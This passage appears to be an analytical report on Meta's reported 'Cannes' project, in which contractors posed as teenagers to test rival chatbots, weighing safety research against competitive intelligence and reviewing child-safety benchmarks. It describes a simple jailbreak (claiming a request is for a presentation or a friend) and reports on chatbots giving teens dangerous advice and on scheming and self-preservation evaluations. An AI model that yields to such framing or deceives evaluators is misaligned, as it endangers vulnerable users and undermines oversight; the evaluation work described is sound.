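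The commentators therefore added arguments but hardly any facts. The lack of facts matters most for motive, since The Decoder and 爱范儿 reached nearly opposite conclusions from the same material. The Decoder started from the danger to teenagers and inferred that the project was for safety, while 爱范儿 started from the rivalry between AI companies and inferred that it was meant for use against competitors. Neither had a document that favoured one inference over the other, so their disagreement mainly reflects what each already thought likely of Meta.

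Arguments about method depend less on inside information. Ticong's and Chowdhury's objections to secrecy, for example, can be judged from facts that Meta has not disputed, without knowing why the company wanted the answers.

### Errors that spread

The most serious error was the claim that Meta had "poisoned" its rivals' models. Chinese coverage did not include this claim from the start, since 凤凰网科技 reported the story without it on 30 June. By 6 July it had appeared in the headline of 快科技's *Meta被曝向竞争对手AI投毒* (2026), a Chinese technology story that credited Tencent's technology news service. Three days later, *Meta被曝投毒AI竞争对手，伪装未成年人发送4.5万条高危诱导* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 经理人杂志, used the word in its headline and a hashtag, and credited 快科技.

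Poisoning a model means planting harmful or misleading material in the data it learns from, so that it later behaves badly. The Cannes contractors asked questions and copied down the answers, which does not by itself change a model. Some AI companies do train on users' conversations, so the test chats could in principle end up in training data, but no outlet reports that this happened or that Meta intended it. One former contractor suspected that Meta was taking data out of its rivals' systems, which is close to the reverse of poisoning.

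Another error was the claim that all three rivals had said Meta broke their terms of service. 经理人杂志 wrote that the companies involved and outside safety bodies had all found a violation, but only Character.AI said so. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter, and Google could not tell from the available information whether the tests had broken its terms, as The Decoder reported. The "outside safety bodies" were probably Chowdhury, who had made the different complaint that the project was non-standard.

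The Next Web wrote that all three companies bar this kind of testing. That was its own reading of their terms, but a hurried rewrite could have turned it into accusations by all three companies, which may explain the mistake. Monitor similarly told readers that the tests had surely broken the terms of use and that the tested companies were investigating, although only OpenAI had said anything like that.

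Some of the numbers also changed. ETtoday reported that one round contained nearly 38,000 prompts and another more than 45,000. The smaller figure should be 3,748, the number in the spreadsheet that WIRED read, and ETtoday itself refers to "several thousand" prompts a few lines later. Monitor wrote that Meta had checked more than 45,000 replies in a single month, but that round finished in August 2025, and nobody has reported when it began.

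爱范儿 also made an unsupported claim, implying that absurd chatbot conversations that had spread on social media were really a competitor's tests. Its headline blamed ChatGPT's blunders on contractors hired by Meta. The contractors put the replies into spreadsheets, and no outlet reports that any of them posted one online.

A summary in *Meta accusata di aver usato falsi profili di adolescenti* (2026), published by the Italian news aggregator Zazoom on 28 July, misstates Meta's defence by reporting that the company denied using fake accounts to test its competitors. No outlet that quotes Meta's statement includes such a denial. Readers who saw only that summary would wrongly think the basic facts were in dispute.

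## What separates safety research from competitive intelligence?

Meta and its critics disagree about what to call Cannes, and few of them have defined their terms. Professionals in medicine, computer security and business have defined most of these terms with some care.

### What counts as safety research

AI safety research has no standard definition, and the nearest models come from other fields. US rules that protect people who take part in studies define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Knowledge is generalizable when it holds beyond the setting it came from. If a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then counts its errors to see whether they fall, the US health department (HHS) regards that as quality improvement rather than research.

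Publication doesn't determine whether a project is research. HHS advises that a plan to publish does not make a project research, and that a project can be research without one. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, likewise accepts in *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026) that hospitals may publish quality improvement work as long as they label it as such.

Meta's silence about its results therefore doesn't by itself disqualify Cannes as research. The work was research if Meta wanted to learn how chatbots in general respond to children in crisis, but closer to quality improvement if it wanted to decide what Meta AI should say. Meta's remark about how companies "refine and improve their systems" sounds more like quality improvement.

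Computer security has a stricter model. The US Department of Justice defines good-faith security research in its policy on when to prosecute hacking. The researcher must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to promote security. A company that wanted both to protect teenagers and to learn how far ahead ChatGPT was would fail the first condition because it had a second purpose. It could still meet the third, which allows secondary uses of the results.

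A chatbot that gives a child dangerous dieting advice has no security flaw in the usual sense. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outside security testers, announced a parallel framework for good-faith AI research. It covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past safety measures, which is roughly what the Cannes guidelines asked for. The framework protects a tester only if the company being tested has adopted it.

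### What counts as competitive intelligence

*Competitive Intelligence White Paper* (Culbert, Jordan and Turoski, 2009) reports two definitions of competitive intelligence in material from the field's professional association, Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Professionals (SCIP). One describes monitoring the competitive environment and analysing the findings to support decisions. The other describes the legal and ethical collection and analysis of information about the "capabilities, vulnerabilities and intentions of business competitors".

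A chatbot's tendency to answer questions it should refuse is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, so the Cannes spreadsheets hold the right kind of information. But the process definition also requires that someone at Meta wanted the answers to guide a decision, such as choosing new safety rules for Meta AI.

Cannes very closely resembles one branch of competitive intelligence. McGonagle (2016), in *Competitive Intelligence*, describes "competitive benchmarking", also called "shadow benchmarking", in which a company compares itself with a competitor without the competitor's cooperation or knowledge. This is awkward for Meta, whose spokesperson defended the project as "benchmarking". The spokesperson presumably meant the word as AI developers use it, but a project can be benchmarking in both senses.

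Competitive intelligence professionals don't treat the term as an accusation. SCIP's second definition requires the practice to be legal and ethical. If posing as children was unethical, then Cannes was not competitive intelligence under that definition.

### Where industrial espionage begins

Culbert and colleagues distinguish competitive intelligence, which relies on lawful sources, from industrial espionage, which is illegal and ranges from theft to bribery. The engineers' association IEEE makes the same distinction in *Competitive Intelligence*, but also counts the use of unethical means as espionage.

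US trade secret law suggests whether Cannes was safety research or competitive intelligence. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that is valuable partly because others can't readily obtain it. It counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a trade secret, but not reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it functions.

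A false birth date is a misrepresentation in the everyday sense, which gives the critics some support. But ChatGPT's replies are hard to call secret when anyone who signed up with the same birth date would get similar ones. The filters and instructions behind those replies may well be secret, though inferring them from thousands of answers looks more like reverse engineering than theft. No outlet reports that a rival has accused Meta of taking trade secrets.

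Gathering competitive intelligence lawfully doesn't always keep a company out of trouble. McGonagle describes how Procter & Gamble commissioned research on its competitor Unilever. The firm it hired used subcontractors, who may have hired others, so some of the people doing the work were three levels removed from Procter & Gamble. Unilever accused one subcontractor of trying to obtain its rubbish. There was no sign that the intelligence firm had broken the law, yet Procter & Gamble paid a settlement believed to be at least $10 million and agreed to stay out of a market niche for years. Meta also had an outside company between itself and the people testing the chatbots, and the case suggests that this would give it little protection.

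### What the professional codes require

SCIP's code of ethics, which McGonagle reproduces, requires members to disclose "all relevant information, including one's identity and organization" before any interview and to promote the code among contractors. SCIP wrote it for its own members, but many companies have adopted it as their policy.

A contractor who claims to be 14 has plainly not disclosed their identity or organisation, but it is less clear that typing to a chatbot counts as an interview. Aqute, a competitive intelligence firm, discussed this problem in *Is it impossible to stick to SCIP's code of ethics?* and found the word "interview" too vague. If it covers every probing contact with a competitor, the disclosure rule would forbid mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as ordinary customers, and might even forbid registering on a rival's website with a made-up email address.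 Aqute argued that what matters is whether the competitor can expect to keep the information confidential, and that this doesn't depend on who is asking.

The rule makes most sense when there is a person to deceive. *The Case for Ethical Competitive Intelligence (CI)*, published on ERE, a website for recruiters, applies it to people who pose as recruiters and use jobs that don't exist to get information from candidates. Those candidates waste their time and may reveal things they shouldn't. The Cannes conversations were with chatbots, not with employees of OpenAI, Google or Character.AI.

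Other professional guidance is divided on deception. Culbert and colleagues suggest that companies bar staff from misrepresenting who they are or why they want information, directly or through third parties. Cannes would clearly breach that rule. But they found no clear and consistent set of ethical norms in the field, and they offered their guidelines only as suggestions. Intellenet's *Code of Ethics*, written for a network of private investigators, accepts the legitimate use of "pretense" as a recognised tool.

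Benchmarking has a code of its own. APQC's *Benchmarking Code of Conduct* (2024) comes from a research organisation that runs comparisons between companies, and the Global Benchmarking Network's *Benchmarking Code of Conduct* (2018) reprints an earlier version in full. Under that version, a company should:

- be willing to give its partner the same type and level of information that it asks for;
- use what it learns only for purposes it has stated to the partner;
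- agree ground rules in advance when the partner is a competitor, and not ask for sensitive data;
- have an ethical third party collect competitors' data and remove the names.

The Global Benchmarking Network's *GBN Benchmarking Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that a company should take legal advice before and during benchmarking with a competitor, and should not go ahead if it is unsure.

As far as anyone knows, Meta did almost none of this. But the code covers companies that agree to show each other their internal workings, and OpenAI never agreed to partner with Meta, so it would be unfair to say that Meta broke the code. It is fairer to conclude that Meta can't defend Cannes by pointing to the good reputation of this kind of benchmarking.

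The code also helps Meta's critics less than it first appears to, because it requires partners to be open with each other but keep information confidential from everyone else. A company that followed it perfectly would not publish its results without permission.

### Five tests

Taken together, the definitions and codes suggest five tests. A project looks more like safety research the more often the answer is yes:

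1. **Purpose:** did the people who ordered the work want to make chatbots safer?
2. **Method:** did the testers avoid any deception or harm that the question didn't require?
3. **Consent:** did the tested companies agree?
4. **Disclosure of results:** did the findings reach anyone outside the testing company who could check them or act on them?
5. **Use:** did the results mainly help to protect users?

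Purpose matters because a worried engineer and a sales strategist could send the same prompt. But outsiders can rarely observe a company's purpose, and a large company may have more than one. Whoever approved the budget for Cannes could have wanted evidence to use against OpenAI, while whoever wrote the prompts could have wanted to protect children. A good purpose also excuses very little, because the Department of Justice makes avoiding harm a separate condition, which a researcher with excellent motives can still fail.

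The method is easier to check, and it matters most to the people it can hurt. In Cannes these were the contractors, some of whom had to write in the voices of abused children. But a considerate method can serve any motive. A company that collects its rivals' published prices harms nobody and is still doing competitive intelligence. Disguise doesn't separate the two either, because Common Sense Media also used invented teenagers when it tested Meta AI.

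Consent gives the tested company a chance to object, to protect its systems and to prepare for what the tester might find. If consent decided what counted as safety research, though, companies could choose their own examiners. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer of the large models behind chatbots offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that their policies often discouraged it. Consent can also be a bad sign, because two competitors might agree to swap information in order to fix prices. This is why the benchmarking codes cover competition law at such length.

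Disclosure lets others repair a fault or challenge a weak result. But it can't settle whether testing was safety research or competitive intelligence, since a company can publish the comparisons it wins and withhold the rest. There are also decent reasons to withhold some findings. For example, a list of prompts that reliably produce dangerous answers would help people seeking those answers until the chatbots' makers had fixed the problem.

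How a company uses the test results is the criterion closest to what most people care about, which is whether anyone ended up safer. But the use comes after the test, so a company can't rely on it to decide in advance whether the test is acceptable. The use can also change, since safety staff could compile a spreadsheet in August and pass it to the marketing department in December.

### Four variations on Cannes

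The tests are easier to apply to altered versions of the case. In each version below, adults send the same prompts from accounts with false ages, and all other details match Cannes unless stated.

| Version | Purpose | Method | Consent | Disclosure | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A university runs the prompts and publishes | Passes | Partly passes | Fails | Passes | Probably passes |
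| Meta runs them with the rivals' consent | Unknown | Mostly passes | Passes | Fails unless Meta shares the results | Unknown |
| Meta runs them secretly but reports dangerous answers to the rivals | Probably passes | Partly passes | Fails | Partly passes | Partly passes |
| Meta keeps everything and changes only its own product | Passes if the changes are for safety | Partly passes | Fails | Fails | Partly passes |

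The university would do no better than Meta on method or consent. Its testers would lie about their ages just as often and read the same disturbing replies. An ethics board might not even have to review the work, because the HHS rules protect living individuals about whom a researcher collects data, and a chatbot is not a living individual. Yet most people would probably find the university's project much less troubling. If so, the fake children are not the only thing that bothers them about Cannes.

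This version changes both who runs the tests and whether the results are published, and publication matters more. If a university kept the answers private, ChatGPT's users would benefit no more than they did from Cannes. A published study would also help Meta's product team, which could read it for free, so even independent safety research can become competitive intelligence.

Consent improves the result on method as well. If OpenAI has agreed to the test, a false birth date no longer deceives the company, although the chatbot still treats the user as a teenager. To keep the test realistic, OpenAI could agree to a testing period of several months without knowing which accounts belonged to testers. The contractors would still have to write the same material, so the method would still not fully pass. Consent also doesn't establish Meta's motive, because the companies could agree to an exchange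 solely to help each other build more popular products.

Reporting the dangerous answers to OpenAI would be better evidence of motive than any press statement, because Meta would be helping to repair a product that competes with Meta AI. The testing would still be competitive intelligence if Meta kept the rest of the spreadsheet, with the ordinary answers and refusals, and used it to see how its own assistant compared. This version comes closest to being both safety research and competitive intelligence, and it is hard to see who would be worse off.

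The last version, in which Meta keeps everything and improves only Meta AI, is the one Meta's defence most naturally suggests and the hardest to classify. Part of HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research is that it should be used primarily to promote the safety of "the class of devices, machines, or online services" to which the tested system belongs, or of their users. Meta AI and ChatGPT belong to the same class, so Meta could argue that making Meta AI safer counts. That reading is generous, because the mention of a class suggests a benefit beyond the tester's own product, and fixing only Meta AI would leave any fault found in ChatGPT in place.

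### Does Cannes have to be one or the other?

The Next Web ended its article by insisting that the two accounts of Cannes could not both be true. It didn't set out the reasoning step by step, but an argument for that conclusion would go roughly like this:

1. Safety research aims to protect users, and competitive intelligence aims to help a company compete.
2. A project has only one of these aims.
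3. Cannes gathered information that would help Meta compete with OpenAI, Google and Character.AI.
4. A project that gathers such information has the aim of helping the company compete.
5. So Cannes was competitive intelligence and not safety research.

The first premise is a fair summary of the definitions, and the third is hard to deny. The fourth is too strong, because information can be useful for a purpose nobody had in mind when collecting it. But the argument's main flaw is its second premise. HHS recognises that some projects aim both to do research and to improve care, and it still applies its research rules to them.

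A single spreadsheet row could serve both safety research and competitive intelligence at Meta. Suppose Gemini responds to a prompt about an eating disorder by declining to give diet tips and suggesting that the user talk to a doctor. Someone writing safety rules for Meta AI could copy that approach, while a product manager could conclude that Google is stricter than Meta. As exploringchatgpt put it, the safety questions were also "competitively valuable questions".

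Meta's defence, that the practice was responsible because its aim was safety, has a similar weakness. It works only if a safety aim makes a method acceptable. A hospital's good intentions don't exempt it from the rules that protect research subjects. Those rules may apply if it tries an untested treatment both to improve care and to find out scientifically whether the treatment works.

The Next Web was right about a narrower claim. If critics who call the safety exercise a disguise mean that nobody at Meta cared about safety, they contradict Meta's account, and one side must be wrong. But that dispute is about Meta's sincerity, and Meta could have sincerely cared about safety and still have carried out competitive intelligence.

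### Who benefits from a result that nobody else sees?

Even if Cannes was both safety research and competitive intelligence, and everyone involved wanted to protect teenagers, a critic could reasonably object that keeping the results secret limits who benefits. OpenAI can't fix a dangerous answer it never hears about, so the testing helps only people who use Meta AI, and only if Meta improves it. On this view, secret safety testing of a rival is ordinary product development that happens to be about safety. Meta would even have a commercial reason not to tell OpenAI about the fault, since parents might prefer Meta AI if ChatGPT became known for such answers.

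The reply is persuasive, but the benefit could still be large because Meta's apps reach so many young people. The improvement might also spread if other companies felt they had to catch up.

Companies keep many tests of their own models private, and people still call those safety work. Meta could cite this in its defense, but a company that tests its own model can fix the faults it finds. When Meta tests ChatGPT in secret, it can't fix the faults it finds, and OpenAI has to discover them for itself.

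## Is this how chatbots are normally tested?

Meta called Cannes "industry-standard" but did not name another company that had done the same. Its contractors tested rivals' chatbots without the rivals' consent, using accounts presented as children's. AI companies routinely do some of these things, but only watchdogs and academics routinely do the others.

### Comparing a chatbot with its rivals

AI companies do study each other's chatbots. According to The Next Web, Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors working on Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote them to match or beat ChatGPT's. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* adds that the contractors worked for Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and that they used ChatGPT to train and improve Bard.

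The Bard project is a precedent for paying outside workers to compare a product with a competitor's, but it has little to do with safety. Neither outlet mentions workers posing as children or trying to provoke dangerous answers. Google also seems to have gone further than Meta admits to, since Meta says it does not train its models on results from testing competitors. If the Bard project was normal, it's normal for AI companies to study rivals to build a better product, which is competitive intelligence.

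A dispute over Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is a closer match because some of the testing concerned safety. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models. The tests covered coding and creative writing, but also child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

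OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, defended this in much the same terms Meta used ten months later. She called it "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic also described benchmarking and safety evaluations as standard practice, and said it would keep access open for them. But it complained that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product.

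OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Meta's competitors, agreed even during a dispute with each other that AI companies may test each other's models for safety. This is the best support for Meta's claim. But OpenAI had used Claude through developer access, and Anthropic evidently knew which access was OpenAI's, because it could cut OpenAI off. OpenAI would have had a much harder time identifying Meta's contractors, who used throwaway email addresses and invented names.

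Companies and researchers affiliated with them sometimes publish such comparisons, including on child safety. *Talking to a 4-Year-Old*, from the AI company Cohere's research community, Cohere Labs, tests a Google model and Cohere's own models on the same items. In one Czech item, a small child mentions what they are wearing, and the chatbot must not ask for more details about their clothes or appearance. Google's Gemma 4 and two Cohere models failed this item.

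### Testing with a rival's consent

In the same month as the dispute over Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had agreed to run on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and compared them with four models that powered ChatGPT at the time. It used Claude's public API, which lets software send prompts to a model. Each company also relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

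OpenAI reported results in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions:** when a user's request clashed with the instructions a developer had given the model, the Claude models followed the developer's slightly more reliably than o3, OpenAI's best performer on this test.
- **Jailbreaks:** the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini against prompts designed to get past a model's trained-in safeguards.
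- **False statements:** the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.
- **Scheming:** o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests of whether a model would deceive people or covertly pursue aims of its own.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. VentureBeat reported that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Anthropic lists its own account of the findings on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

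The joint exercise shows that direct competitors can test each other openly and publish results that don't always favour the tester. But OpenAI called it "first-of-its-kind", so testing with consent was not standard in August 2025 either. If Meta had wanted permission for Cannes, it would have found no established way to ask for it. The exercise also did not cover teenagers, and an API test would not show how a chatbot treats an account with a 14-year-old's birth date.

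OpenAI warned that the comparison in one of its tests was unfair. People had found the hostile prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to other models, which may have weaknesses that nobody looked for. Cannes could have had the same problem. If Covalen's workers reworded their prompts until ChatGPT gave a bad answer and someone then put the same prompts to Meta AI, ChatGPT would look worse than it was.

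### Posing as children

Watchdogs and journalists regularly pose as children to test chatbots. The Wall Street Journal and Common Sense Media both tested Meta AI this way in 2025. The best-known test of ChatGPT that year came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that wants online safety laws to cover chatbots. It published its results in August, the month Meta's contractors finished the big Cannes round.

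For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers opened three accounts as American 13-year-olds. One persona was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third was interested in alcohol and drugs. Each persona had 20 prompts, which the researchers had fixed in advance (Vilcarino, 2025). They then repeated each set 20 times through the API, so 60 different prompts produced 1,200 responses.

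*Fake friend*, the full write-up, classed 638 of the responses, or 53 per cent, as harmful. Of those, 297 also contained follow-up suggestions, some of which encouraged the user to continue with the harmful topic. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for the Associated Press article *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. They found that ChatGPT usually gave a warning, and often a crisis line, but then provided detailed plans for drug use, dieting or self-injury. When it refused, a researcher could get the answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend.

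The 53 per cent figure isn't the failure rate for real 13-year-olds. The researchers chose prompts about three dangerous subjects and collected the 1,200 responses through the API, so the birth dates on the accounts probably did not affect those responses. The birth dates may not have mattered much in the app either. O'Brien and Ortutay report that when a supposed 13-year-old asked about alcohol, the stated age did not appear to affect ChatGPT's response. Only someone using an account with a child's birth date could have discovered that.

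Some watchdog tests focus on one company. In September 2025, the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025) published a test of Character.AI using accounts that posed as children. Its researchers logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction, including characters that insisted they were human or complained of feeling abandoned when the child was away.

The 2026 tests compare more products. In March, CCDH and CNN published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists ten chatbots, including Meta AI and all three that Cannes covered, though Desmarais (2026) counted nine. The researchers used one account in the United States and one in Ireland and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

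ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped the supposed attacker in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97 per cent, and only Perplexity, at 100 per cent, did worse. This public comparison of Meta AI with its main rivals appeared while Cannes was probably still running.

The newest of these tests came out about two weeks after WIRED's article on Cannes. Common Sense Media set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old and ran more than 2,600 searches on Google's AI search features. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that the features failed all five of the organisation's tests for severe harm.

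Software can also play the child. KORA, a child-safety testing project, has a computer program pose as a child in 1,144 conversations, 104 with each of 11 consumer apps, and another AI model judges the replies. A company that used this method would not need hundreds of people to write as a child in crisis. People would still have to check that the program sounds like a child and that the judge's scores make sense, but this takes far fewer of them.

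These testers don't compete with the companies they test. The nearest precedent from inside a competitor is *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Most of its authors work for Microsoft, which sells the Copilot chatbot. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and asked them to judge chatbots' answers. To get the answers, they wrote messages in the voices of young people facing abuse, eating disorders and similar problems, and sent them to LMArena, a website that returns replies from two models chosen at random.

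In this study, then, company researchers sent child personas' messages to chatbots that may have included a competitor's. That is a precedent for writing to chatbots as a child, but not for the rest of Cannes, because the researchers used only 12 scenarios, did not have to open an account with a false birth date at OpenAI or Google, had approval from an ethics board and published their findings.

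### What a sound benchmark needs

Meta and Covalen both described Cannes as benchmarking, and researchers have published several benchmarks for young people's safety since early 2025. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025), written by staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, draws on pupils' real messages to classroom chatbots. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an IBM employee, has separate prompts for children and teenagers. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers every age up to 18.

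Two newer benchmarks appeared in 2026. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, which focuses on younger children. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, 2026) tests whether models recognise danger early, for example when an adult wants help manipulating a child.

| Benchmark | Ages | Prompts | Scoring | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MinorBench, by Khoo and colleagues | Children, mostly as 12-year-olds | 299 | Share of prompts refused | 4 to 29 per cent with a basic instruction, 22 to 97 per cent with the strictest |
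| Safe-Child-LLM, by Jiao and colleagues | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 | Safe or harmful, plus a scale from 0 (best) to 5 | 71.5 to 95 per cent of answers safe |
| SproutBench, by Xing and colleagues | 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18 | 1,283 stated | 0 to 5 (best) on six measures | Averages of 3.26 to 4.61 |
| KIDBench, by Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500, plus versions that hint at a child | 1 to 5 (best) on six measures | 2.74 to 3.31 with no sign of a child, above 3.8 when told the age |
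| CAREBench, by Krishna-Kumar | Minors | 500 | Failure rate | 2 to 58 per cent |

The scores in different rows can't be compared because the benchmarks use different prompts and scoring. A model that looks safe on one may look dangerous on another. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, for instance, reports that the average model failed in nearly half of KORA's scenarios, a much worse result than the one in *Safe-Child-LLM*. So if Meta had a figure for how often ChatGPT failed in Cannes, it would mean little to anyone who didn't know which prompts and scoring Meta had used.

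A sound benchmark starts with a fixed list of prompts, so that every chatbot gets the same questions and others can repeat the test. Publishing the details also lets outsiders catch mistakes. For example, Xing and colleagues report 1,283 prompts, but they describe adapting 200 and generating 683, which makes 883, and their list of prompts by type adds up to 1,186. The Cannes prompts were recorded in spreadsheets, but the available reports don't show whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI all received the same ones.

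The scoring rule is harder to get right. MinorBench, by Khoo and colleagues, measures how often a chatbot refuses and treats a higher rate as safer. Cha and colleagues point out that a refusal can be one more barrier for a young person who is already reluctant to seek help. The professionals they interviewed wanted chatbots to find out more about the situation, explain the risks and lead the child to a person who could help. When self-harm prompts in KIDBench gave no sign of a child's age, 83.8 per cent of answers were refusals without adequate guidance. A chatbot that gave such answers could score very well in MinorBench's self-harm category.

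More detailed scales help, but people can still disagree about how to apply them. Jiao and colleagues distinguish a bare refusal from one that explains the danger and suggests help. But their example of "partial compliance", a fairly bad score, is an answer that warns a child about the harm of an eating disorder behaviour and recommends seeing a healthcare professional. Another scorer could reasonably put that answer near the top of the scale. If Covalen's workers scored replies as well as copying them, hundreds of people would have had to agree on cases like this.

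Testing single replies also misses some dangers. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of conversations about adolescent mental health, argues that a refusal score does not show whether a model notices risks that build up over time or stays safe when a teenager resists its advice. It therefore compares how chatbots respond to different reactions from a teenager within the same scenario. Arif and colleagues found that quality could fall by almost one point on their five-point scale over a conversation.

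Testers need to record which model they tested and how they set it up. Jiao and colleagues log the model, the time and the settings for every answer. The set-up can change the result greatly. Khoo and colleagues varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3 per cent of the prompts when told only that it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97 per cent when told to help 12-year-olds with maths and ignore anything irrelevant.

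Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't see those instructions, and the companies can change them at any time, so answers collected in August 2025 and April 2026 may have been produced under different instructions. To make their results comparable, the Cannes testers would have had to record at least the date, the app and the age on the account.

The age on the account can change the chatbot's answers, so it is worth recording. Arif and colleagues found that telling a model it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11 raised its average score by 1.667 points out of 5. A tester who never states the user's age may therefore underestimate how well the chatbot treats children when it is told their age.

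A benchmark also needs harmless questions as a control. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on MinorBench but be useless to a child. MinorBench's very high refusal rates came from the instruction to ignore anything irrelevant to maths. When the researchers added a reminder to keep answers safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old, every model refused less often, so the test partly measured how strictly a model stuck to maths. KIDBench includes harmless requests for information to catch this problem. Nothing reported about Cannes shows that Meta used such controls, and the guidelines called for prompts that should trigger the safety systems.

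Finally, a company that wants to know how safe its own product is has to test it with the same prompts. *MinorBench* tested one of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 70B, this way in March 2025. With the basic instruction, Llama refused 8.4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 5.7 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. With the strictest instruction, Llama refused 92.6 per cent and the other two refused slightly more. Meta could have read these results for free, five months before the big Cannes round ended, but it would not have learned how the consumer apps treated teenagers, or anything about Character.AI.

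A benchmark can rank chatbots without tens of thousands of prompts. With 299 prompts, Khoo and colleagues could usually estimate a refusal rate to within about five percentage points. If Meta's contractors split 45,000 prompts evenly among three chatbots, each chatbot got 15,000, which would narrow the margin to less than one point, more precision than most product decisions need.

The scale could have an innocent explanation, however. If Meta wanted separate results for ten subjects, three languages and five ages, it would have 150 combinations to test, and 15,000 prompts would provide only 100 for each. The size of Cannes suggests that Meta wanted much more detail than a simple ranking of the three chatbots, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted something other than a benchmark.

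### How Cannes compares with the precedents

"None reported" in this table means that the available accounts do not mention the feature, so it may still have been present.

| Case | Tester | Consent | Child personas | Scale | Published by the tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannes | Contractors for a competitor | No | Yes, with fake accounts | More than 45,000 prompts in one round | No |
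| Bard and ChatGPT | Contractors for a competitor | None reported | None reported | Unknown | None reported |
| OpenAI's tests of Claude | A competitor | Anthropic allowed safety tests but objected to other uses | None reported | Unknown | None reported |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation | Two competitors | Yes | None reported | Six models in OpenAI's report | Yes |
| CCDH's test of ChatGPT, 2025 | A watchdog | None reported | Yes, with fake accounts | 1,200 responses to 60 prompts | Yes |
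| CCDH and CNN's test, 2026 | A watchdog and a broadcaster | None reported | Yes, with fake accounts | More than 700 responses | Yes |
| Common Sense Media's test of Google search, 2026 | A watchdog | None reported | Yes, with accounts set up for children | More than 2,600 searches | Yes |
| Cha and colleagues | Researchers mostly at Microsoft | None reported | Yes, in the prompts only | 12 scenarios | Yes |
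| Khoo and colleagues | A government agency | None reported | Yes, in the prompts only | 299 prompts, put to six models under four instructions | Yes |

It is normal for an AI company to compare rival products, including on safety, and for a watchdog to pose as a child. Testing without asking first seems to be common among both. The scale is also less unusual than it looks, since MinorBench collected about 7,200 answers with software. Still, none of the other cases with a known size comes close to Meta's 45,000 prompts.

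None of these precedents involved a company using fake child accounts to test a competitor without its consent and leaving the results unpublished. The watchdogs that used fake accounts published their findings, and OpenAI saw CCDH's report the day before it came out. The companies that tested rivals either had permission for safety tests or, as far as anyone has reported, did not pose as children. On the public evidence, Chowdhury was right that Cannes fell outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation.

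Companies rarely announce that they are secretly testing a competitor, so the evidence is incomplete. Cannes became public through internal documents and people who talked to WIRED, and the details of OpenAI's tests of Claude came out during a dispute. Google or OpenAI may have run a similar project with teenage personas that nobody has leaked. If so, Cannes could be common practice, but Meta would still have to point to an example before anyone could call it a standard.

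## What could the answers tell Meta, and how could it use them?

The Decoder reported that the internal documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the replies, so their use can only be inferred from what such data is good for. A spreadsheet of chatbot replies to supposed teenagers could help Meta write better answers, train a model, deal with regulators and courts, or embarrass a competitor. Each use needs somewhat different data and would leave different records.

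### What the spreadsheets can measure

The simplest measure Meta could take from the answers is a chatbot's refusal rate. If ChatGPT declined 120 of 239 prompts about sex or romance, its refusal rate on that subject would be about 50 per cent. By reading the replies, Meta could also work out the share that mention a crisis line or the share that contain dangerous instructions.

Any such rate is an estimate, because a different batch of prompts would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

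1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

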